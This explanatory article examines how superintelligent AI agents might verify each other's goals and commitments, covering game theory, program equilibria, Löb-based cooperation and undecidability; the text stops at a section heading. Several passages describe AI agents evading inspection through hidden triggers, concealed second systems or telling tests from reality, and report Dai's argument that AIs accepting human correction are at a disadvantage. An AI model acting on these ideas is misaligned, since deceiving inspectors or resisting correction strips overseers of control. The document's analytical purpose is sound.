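# Can superintelligent agents verify one another's goals and commitments?

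## What agents without a common enforcer need to know about each other

Verification between AI agents means finding out what another agent wants and what it will do, using better evidence than its own word. The problem is hardest for superintelligent agents, AI systems that outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because there may be no court or police force strong enough to punish them. The agent that does the checking is called the inspector, and the other is the inspected agent. In mutual verification, each agent is both.

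Suppose two such agents, A and B, each control factories, power plants and computing centres, and each could badly damage the other. Both would gain from a treaty to stop building weapons and spend the resources on something else. Two companies in a similar position would sign a contract and rely on the courts. Many proposed safeguards for today's AI agents work similarly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists contract terms, named arbitrators, cancellation periods and records of past conduct. It warns that arbitration runs only at human speed and that reputation fails if an agent can return under a new identity. A and B have no higher authority to enforce a contract or run these safeguards.

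### Why a promise changes nothing

Game theorists model this situation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (here, keeps the treaty) or defects (secretly breaks it). The payoffs below come from New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

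In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument only requires each player to know its own payoffs. Making the players more intelligent does not change the outcome.

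If A promises to cooperate, the payoffs in the table don't change. A still gains 2 by breaking its word if B cooperates, and 1 if B defects. B can work this out, and it knows that A would make the same promise if it planned to defect, so B learns nothing from the promise.

Taking turns does not help either. The encyclopedia recounts David Hume's example of two farmers, one with corn ripe today and the other with corn ripe tomorrow. Whoever helped first would have to count on the other's gratitude, so neither helps and both lose their harvest. Even seeing the other player's intentions would not solve the problem, since an agent can form an intention, show it and then drop it once doing so benefits the agent.

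A court would solve this by fining defectors more than 2 points, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other side did. Repeating the game can also encourage cooperation. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*, and each player answers a defection by defecting forever after. Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *p*), while a betrayal is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal when *p* is at least one half. But this assumes that the betrayed party is still able to retaliate. The threat of retaliation therefore offers the least protection in the treaties with the most at stake, where one successful betrayal could destroy the other side.

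The remaining option is for the agents to restrict themselves. A commitment is a restriction on an agent's future actions, and it is credible if others have good reason to believe that it will hold. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts an actor as committed when going back on the chosen course would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. If A simply gave up the ability to defect, B could defect and collect 5 while A got 0. A therefore needs a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other party does or has bound itself to do. For example, A could commit to cooperating if B has made a matching commitment. Two programs that can read each other's code could in principle make commitments of this kind. Such commitments work only if A can tell whether B has made one.

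### The causes of costly conflict

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that anarchy, the lack of any authority above states to stop them from fighting, is a common but incomplete explanation for war. War is expensive, so both sides should prefer a deal that avoids the expense. In his example, two states bargain over $100. Either can go to war instead, at a cost of $20 to each, for an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, two risk-neutral states will both prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Since the costs are positive, such a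 division always exists, provided that the states can divide the prize finely enough. An explanation for war therefore has to show why states fail to find such a division or to stick to it.

Fearon's first answer is private information. Each state knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a motive to exaggerate both. If both states are certain they will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They can't resolve this by talking, because a weak state would also claim to be strong.

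Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Two states can agree on all the facts and still fail to reach a deal if one of them will later have a reason to break it. A rising power might sincerely offer not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that offer once it is strong, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. Fearon also considered prizes that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. For instance, a lottery could settle who gets an indivisible holy site, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result.

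In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this analysis to AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with at least broadly human abilities). Clifton keeps private information and the inability to commit as causes of conflict, and adds miscoordination. In the worst case of miscoordination, two agents make incompatible commitments. For example, A binds itself to accept no less than $60 of the $100, and B does the same before either learns of the other's decision. Verification is a remedy for the other two causes, but here inspection would reveal the clash without undoing it. Clifton holds that no amount of skill at disclosure or commitment solves this problem, though agents could soften it by agreeing beforehand to bargain again if their demands collide.

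AGIs could disclose information and commit to agreements in ways that states cannot. An AGI could copy itself and let the other AGI study the copy. If full disclosure would expose a dangerous weakness, both sides could have copies inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. The parties could also build a new agent together to carry out the treaty. Clifton nonetheless gives three reasons why very capable agents might fail to do any of this.

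Strategic pressure could discourage agents from making themselves or their successors transparent, because doing so could take time and effort, and an agent may fall fatally behind if its rivals expand in the meantime. Early AGIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. Finally, an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that nobody can summarise it, and others could learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations of the agent in many hypothetical situations.

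Strategic pressure and missing abilities are mainly problems of an early period, and agents that survive it may no longer face them. The limit on computation seems more likely to last, because the agents being inspected may grow more complex as fast as their inspectors grow more capable. Clifton presents all three as plausible considerations and does not estimate how likely each one is.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between AIs and humans. He expects both of its main mechanisms to be unusually strong because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot readily interpret AI systems, and an AI's power may jump suddenly. Two AIs might understand each other better than humans can understand either. But sudden jumps in power would be just as much of a problem between them, because a treaty that suits both today may not suit one that becomes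 ten times stronger next month.

### Goals, commitments and capabilities

What A can learn about B depends a good deal on whether it is checking a capability, a goal or a commitment.

Capabilities are the easiest of these to demonstrate. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a protocol in which two agents that have never met set each other tasks and check the answers, with no central authority or prior trust. The method can be entirely public because its security comes from generating new tasks in each session. An agent without the ability being tested cannot produce the right answers, but an agent with it can fail on purpose. The test can therefore establish the minimum an agent can do, but not the maximum, which a party to a disarmament treaty would rather know.

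Goals are hard to test this way because an agent that means to keep the treaty and one that is waiting for a good moment to break it both have reason to give reassuring answers. Evidence about goals has to come instead from the agent's internal workings, how it came to be, or choices that would require an impostor to give up too much.

A commitment is narrower than a goal, and an inspector can sometimes check it without knowing what the agent wants. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an AI agent that books a trip under a contract that caps spending at 2,000, allows disclosure only to the consulate and requires hotels rated 7 or higher. The agent submits a proof that each action complies with the contract, and a small checking program carries out the action only if the proof is correct. But this arrangement covers only what somebody thought to write down, and it depends on a checker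 that stands between the agent and the world, a position that one agent would be reluctant to give another. Knowing an agent's goals would be more useful, because an agent that wants an agreement to succeed will also behave well in situations the text does not mention.

### Four links

Suppose B lets A read its complete code, and A concludes that the program would never launch an attack. Before A can safely disarm, four things have to be true:

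1. **The inspected code has the property.** A's conclusion about the program is correct for every situation the program might meet, including rare ones that A did not think to try.
2. **This code is what runs.** B has not shown A one program while another one controls its factories.
3. **Nothing else runs beside it.** B has no second copy elsewhere, no hired agent and no weapon on a timer that will act whatever the inspected program does.
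4. **It stays this way.** B will not rewrite the program, or replace it with a successor, after A has finished looking.

Knowing for certain that three of these are true is of little use if the fourth is false. If A is 95 percent sure of each and the four are independent, it should be about 81 percent sure that all four are true.

Greater intelligence also helps more with checking whether code has a property than with finding out whether B has hidden a second system. The first is a question about computation, so a more intelligent agent can get further with it. The second may require physically searching everything B owns, and an agent that is brilliant at reading programs could still have no way to get inside a sealed building.

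### Some tools from logic and cryptography

A check is *sound* if it never passes a bad agent and *complete* if it never fails a good one. It is easy to make a check sound by failing every agent, or complete by passing every agent. Achieving both with reasonable effort is difficult, and many practical methods allow a small, known chance of error.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The textbook candidate is multiplication of two very large prime numbers, because the product is easy to compute but recovering the primes from it is extremely slow by the standard methods. Cryptographers trust particular candidates largely because skilled people have tried and failed to reverse them, but those failures are weaker evidence of security against a superintelligent opponent.

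A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. If A records the hash of the code it inspected, it can later check whether a file presented by B contains the same code. The hash does not show whether the code is safe or whether any machine is running it.

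A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message was signed with that private key and has not changed since. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true or that the signer will keep a promise made in it. If a software agent copies itself along with its private key, the signature also can't show which copy signed.

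All of these tools exploit differences in difficulty between tasks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* relies on a related difference, which is that confirming a proof is easier than finding one. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, and the checker only has to confirm it.

### Cheap verification or law

The idea that AIs could manage all this efficiently goes back at least to the SL4 mailing list, an early forum for discussing advanced AI. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep managers and staff working for the owners' interests. Dai thought AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals,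 checking it during construction, and handing over everything they own to it. This checking seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing agent runs. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a world with a single top-level decision-maker.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also argued that an AI that lets humans correct it or shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

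The point about laws was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson. His *Prefer Law To Values* argues that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether robots and humans live under the same law. Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire to, where respect for property matters more than the neighbours' values. Robots that use one legal system for disputes among themselves and with humans would have reason to keep it working. Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* adds that ganging up on a well-integrated group is risky, because the victims hear of the plan early and can retaliate, and everyone else wonders who will be next.

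However, law also rests on commitment. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes it as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict, which works as long as most of the group, weighted by power, does not change its mind. Members need not read each other's code, because they rely on the combined power of the rest. If AIs can easily inspect one another, powerful ones can do without this arrangement, and humans lose whatever protection it would have given them. If inspection is difficult, the AIs have their own reason to maintain something like courts. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that those courts might still not protect humans, just as people never respected the property rights of dodos.

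The disagreement therefore depends largely on how hard it would be for agents to check each other, which neither writer measured. Dai's claim about new agents is a judgement about what seems easier, and the 2019 post says easy coordination is likely, then asks readers whether they agree. Hanson argues for shared law without considering what happens if the robots can check each other.

The resources that verification requires also affect whether a multipolar world, one with several independent powers, can last. Without verification, the causes of war that Fearon identified remain. Each power arms against what it cannot see, and one that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to strike first, possibly until a single power is left. If verification takes very few resources, treaties could hold, but if Dai is right, the powers may then agree to merge into a single decision-maker. A lasting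 multipolar world needs checks that are good enough to support treaties between agents that still prefer to remain separate, and that take less from each side than the treaty adds. In the game above, a treaty raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3, so an inspection that lowers either side's payoff by more than 2 points leaves that side worse off than having no treaty.

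## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

Inspection could achieve the most if A and B could read each other's complete code, and if that code alone acted for them and never changed. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1980s. They found that two such agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even if they meet only once, without a court or any threat of later retaliation.

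### Choosing a program instead of a move

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses a move. In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player instead submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then makes the move for its owner. The payoffs stay the same. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same set-up and numbers.

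A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither owner would gain by submitting a different one if the other's stayed the same. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and its further development to Moshe Tennenholtz (2004).

If the programs could not read each other, this would change nothing. B could swap a cooperating program for a defecting one, A's program would still make the same move, and B would collect 5. When A's program can read B's, the swap changes the input to A's program and so may change its move.

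### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that uses this ability compares the opponent's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. When both owners submit this program, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the program to a 1984 paper by McAfee. Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each published versions of it later.

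This kind of verification takes almost no computation, because it only requires comparing two files or their hashes. Neither program has to understand the other's code.

This approach works only if both sides write exactly the same program. Oesterheld pointed out in an interview with Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the podcast AXRP, that one extra space is enough to break it. A harmless rewording also breaks it. If A's program is "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and B's is "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", the two defect against each other. Parties that can talk beforehand could agree on a text. That is harder when they write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, and the programs must also do many other things.

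A looser comparison can be fooled. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. A has to check a semantic property of B, meaning a property of what the program does, and the appearance of B's code is poor evidence of that.

### How much conditional commitments can support

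Copy-checking can enforce many agreements besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", the game theory term for a result about which payoffs an equilibrium can deliver. In the version given in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a program equilibrium can deliver a set of payoffs exactly when they are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are *feasible* if the players could produce them by each choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that is 1, which a player can always get by defecting.

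To enforce such an agreement, both owners submit a program that plays the agreed part if the opponent's program matches and punishes the opponent if it doesn't. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first player would like to defect, but any change to its program would reduce its payoff to at most 1. The second player could lower its rate of cooperation to one third, at which point the first would get 1, the same as under mutual defection.

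Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result in 2010, the commitment folk theorem. It covers conditional commitments of any kind, including contracts, laws and software. In a two-player game, voluntary conditional commitments can support every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. As Critch, Dennis and Russell explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Tennenholtz lets the programs randomise while they run, whereas Kalai and his co-authors have the owners randomise when they pick a commitment. The Kalai framework also lets an owner decide whether the other side may read its commitment.

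So mutual transparency can remove the commitment problem, but the parties still have to reach an agreement. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because the best response to a program that always defects is to defect. There are also countless cooperative equilibria that favour one side or the other. If A submits a copy-checking program for an even split and B submits one for a split that favours B, each program punishes the other. Clifton describes this kind of miscoordination, which may occur even between agents that can read each other perfectly.

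### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program, which Critch and colleagues call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all formal proofs up to *k* characters long for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can describe any program by encoding it as a number.

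No opponent can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it never gets the payoff of 0 for cooperating with a defector. An extra space in the opponent's code does not prevent such a proof.

The outcome is less obvious when DUPOC meets another DUPOC. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. If each program instead ran the other to see what it would do, neither would finish. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what the two DUPOCs would do. About 95 percent predicted that neither would find a proof and both would defect.

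In fact they cooperate if *k* is large enough, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, then it can also prove *P* itself. If the system is sound, the quoted sentence is true for every *P*, but the system can prove it only for statements it can prove anyway.

Let *P* be "the two DUPOCs cooperate". Anyone who reads their code can see that if *P* has a short enough proof, both searches will find it and both programs will cooperate, which makes *P* true. The condition of the theorem holds, so a proof of *P* exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

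Critch and colleagues summarise the proof behind this in four steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, the two programs will cooperate". Logic permits sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that *S* is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that *S* is provable. Combining this with *S*, it can prove that the programs will cooperate.
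3. If it can prove that, both searches succeed and the programs do cooperate. So if *S* is provable, the programs cooperate. But that is just what *S* says, so steps 2 and 3 together amount to a proof of *S*.
4. *S* is therefore provable, and the programs cooperate.

A single sentence that refers to itself replaces the endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves."

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but any real program must eventually stop searching. In 2019, Critch proved a version for bounded searches. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough. This bounded version shows that a large enough limit *k* exists but doesn't give its value.

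Searching for the proof could still be slow, because going through all strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a sensible search strategy could run on an ordinary computer. Verification of this kind may therefore take little computation for parties that know what to look for and a great deal for those that don't.

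Programs can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is at least one half and *k* is large, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 percent when *q* is 95 percent.

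DUPOC requires its opponent to be legible. If the opponent's code is too tangled for the search to prove that it will cooperate, DUPOC defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues consider this a serious practical weakness, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

### Openness can also produce defection

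DUPOC has a counterpart called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CUPOD never exploits a cooperating opponent, because a sound proof system can't prove that such an opponent will defect.

Critch and colleagues proved that two CUPODs defect against each other for large *k*, although one would expect them to cooperate more readily than two DUPOCs. The argument is the same as before with the moves exchanged. If there were a proof that both CUPODs defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Oesterheld told Filan that the logic is the same whichever move is the good one. A program that makes a certain move when it finds a proof that its opponent will do the same ends up making that move against its copy, so the designer's choice of move matters a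 lot.

The amount of computation available can also reverse an outcome. If CUPOD's proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to be sure of its bad intentions. If they become transparent to each other while still following a CUPOD-like policy, the expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions switch to a DUPOC-like policy first. The same would apply to two AI powers whose peace depends partly on uncertainty. Letting in each other's inspectors could leave them worse off if they haven't first settled what each will do with the findings.

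### Cooperating by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that doesn't use logic. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, except that here the earlier rounds are simulated.

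When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At every level there is a chance ε that the program cooperates without simulating the other. Eventually one does, and every program further up the chain copies that move, so both of the original programs are certain to cooperate.

Now suppose that B submits a program that always defects. With probability ε, A's program cooperates anyway and B gets 5. With probability 1 − ε it simulates B, sees a defection and defects as well, so B gets 1. On average B earns

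5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

B would have earned 3 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by always defecting as long as 1 + 4ε is at most 3, which means ε is at most 1/2. The limit in Oesterheld's 2022 note is 2/3 because a lone defector there earns 4 instead of 5.

A program could cheat more subtly by defecting only some of the time. When ε = 1/2, A cooperates three quarters of the time with a program that tosses a fair coin to choose its move. That program earns 3.125, slightly more than an honest one. With these payoffs, ε must be at most 1/3 to make every such mixture unprofitable. In practice one would choose a much smaller value, so that defectors gain as little as possible.

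A smaller ε makes the chain of simulations longer. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or roughly 1/ε.

| ε | Payoff of a program that always defects | Average number of nested simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1.004 | 999 |

Some runs are much longer than average. At ε = 0.01, about one in 150 goes more than 500 levels deep. A ten-line program can handle that, but with superintelligent agents, each level might mean running an entire agent. Filan found it wasteful that two such programs keep simulating each other without gaining new information. Oesterheld agreed and suggested a shortcut in which the program first analyses its opponent, establishes that the chain can only end in cooperation, and skips the intermediate steps. This shortcut requires some of the reasoning about code that simulation was supposed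 to avoid.

With a third player, the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues note that if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. At ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so the tenth level alone would contain more than 900 simulations on average. Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go. Simulating programs can then support every feasible payoff that gives each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulating programs cannot reach everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem without this shared randomness.

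### Whether different designs cooperate

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that two agents can cooperate even if A's engineers prefer proofs and B's prefer simulation. When DUPOC faces the simulating program, it can establish two facts from the code. First, if DUPOC cooperates, the simulating program will too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's move. Second, if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DUPOC will cooperate. Together these imply that if the simulating program provably cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the simulating program provably cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

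The note covers two more designs. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") looks for a proof of the weaker claim that the opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does. PrudentBot resembles DUPOC but also requires a proof that the opponent would defect, at least with high probability, against a program that always defects. Against an opponent that would cooperate regardless, DUPOC and the simulating program cooperate and earn 3, while PrudentBot defects and earns 5. Critch and colleagues think this could matter in a large population, because unconditional defectors survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators.

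All four designs cooperate with one another, provided PrudentBot does not require more certainty than the simulating program's ε allows. Only the copy-checking program does not cooperate with them, because it defects against every other design and they defect in return. Two powers could therefore use different designs, as long as they agreed to choose from those that respond to behaviour.

The proofs about DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot in this note ignore limits on the length of the proof search. Ignoring these limits is harmless for DUPOC, because of Critch's bounded theorem, but not for PrudentBot.

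### Machine-checked outcomes and an open question

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds this theory with explicit limits on proof length. It does so in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, and the work took about two months. Nobody has to trust the agents, because Lean's core accepts only valid proofs.

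Duclaux and colleagues settle what DUPOC and CUPOD do when they meet, which Critch and colleagues had left open. CUPOD is DUPOC with the two moves exchanged throughout. Duclaux and colleagues set up their proof system so that exchanging the moves in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC cannot be the one that cooperates, because then CUPOD would have exploited it. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit *k*.

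Duclaux and colleagues also proved that, for large *k*, a program called DIMCID defects against everyone. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and Critch and colleagues had wrongly stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. They had marked this example as easy, and the program is only a few lines long. Experts can evidently mispredict a program's behavior even when they can read all of its code.

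The formalisation settles the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. One of them pairs DUPOC with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. That program finds no such proof about DUPOC, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove, within *k* characters, that the other program's search of length *k* finds nothing, and nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If none does, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it, even though it can read all of that program's code. In the terms of the first section, the check is sound but may not be complete.

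PrudentBot has the same difficulty. To cooperate with DUPOC, it has to prove that DUPOC would defect against an unconditional defector, which means proving that DUPOC's search would fail. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version of PrudentBot with a limited search, and whether it cooperates with DUPOC, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same unsolved problem.

They also simulated which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of eight programs and let the programs that earned more than average spread. The simulations used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. When they added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one particular opponent, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation. These results are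 encouraging for the problem of choosing among equilibria, but they cover only a few programs, which the researchers picked themselves.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Real agents would rarely see all of each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also model *partial transparency*. Both players choose from a known, finite list of programs. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the list, such as "70 percent DUPOC, 30 percent unconditional defector". The program the opponent actually submitted determines this belief. The model reduces to the program game if the belief always identifies the right program with certainty, and effectively to the ordinary game, where players choose moves directly, if the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

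In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, each of the eight programs works out which opponents on the list it would cooperate with. It cooperates if those opponents have a combined probability of at least α, a number that measures its caution. Transparency is the share, from 0 to 1, of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. The researchers generated the beliefs in two ways, one that made programs harder to tell apart if they behaved similarly and one that did so if their code looked similar. They then looked for the lowest level of transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

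| Caution α | Transparency needed, similarity in behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With α at 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency, but accepting some risk greatly reduced the transparency needed. However, accepting risk means that the cautious version of DUPOC is no longer safe from exploitation, since its actual opponent may be one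 of those that would not have passed.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. They depend on the assumption that the disputed proofs about failed searches do not fit within the limit. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold at each level of caution. The thresholds also depend on how crudely the programs use their information. In these experiments, each of the eight opponents leads to a different belief whenever transparency is above zero, so a cleverer program could in principle identify its opponent.

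### Undetectable deviations

The amount of partial information matters less than whether it distinguishes programs that keep an agreement from those that break it. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this with the concept of *undetectable deviations*. A player has them if, for any program it might submit, any belief it might receive and any move it might want to make, there is a substitute program that makes that move and looks exactly like the original to the other side.

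They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game's equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose that A and B have submitted programs that cooperate with each other, and B replaces its program with a look-alike that defects. A's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and B's payoff rises from 3 to 5. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. This holds however intelligent A's program is and however elaborate its conditions are, because it can only react to what it receives.

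In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate undetectably. Duclaux and colleagues show that in any such equilibrium, a player with this ability must be making its best move against whatever the other player does. If only B has the ability, B defects, and A can then do no better than defect too, even though any deviation by A would be detected. An agent that wants others to trust it therefore has its own reason to give up the ability to deviate undetectably, and being open about its present intentions is no substitute.

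In the theorem's terms, each obstacle to real inspection is a way for an agent to have look-alikes. If A can only test B's answers, a program with a hidden trigger, a rare input that changes its behaviour, looks the same as a safe one. Duclaux and colleagues make the general point that testing deters cheating only if the inspected agent cannot tell a test from the real situation. Having the full code helps only as far as A can work out what the code does. Obfuscation, or the general limits on what any procedure can decide about programs, may lead A to the same conclusion about two agents that behave differently. Every program B shows has a look-alike if B can run a different program, keeps a second system hidden, or can rewrite the program after A has left.

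But the theorem applies only if every program a player could submit has a look-alike, and an agreement needs just one suitable program on each side that doesn't have one. If each side can recognise the other's treaty program beyond doubt, both programs can cooperate when they read each other's code and defect when they read anything else. A and B could then cooperate without reading most of each other's workings, as long as small, readable programs had real control over everything the treaty covers.

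## What undecidability theorems rule out

Two agents can rely on each other's treaty programs only if each can distinguish a program that would keep the treaty from one that would break it. Two results from the theory of computation, Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem, limit how well any method can do this. Some researchers have concluded from them that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. That conclusion needs premises beyond the theorems, and several of those premises fail when the inspected agent wants to pass the inspection.

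### The halting problem

Some programs eventually finish, or *halt*, and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine from a program's code and input whether it will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next step or never.

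Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads programs and must keep out any that would ever open a safe. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so the program will never open the safe if the conjecture is true. The program has only a few lines of code and hides nothing, but the gatekeeper can't classify it without settling the conjecture. In Pérez-Acle's tests, it had not opened the safe after a million steps. The same uncertainty can affect a treaty.

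### An agent that does the opposite of the verdict

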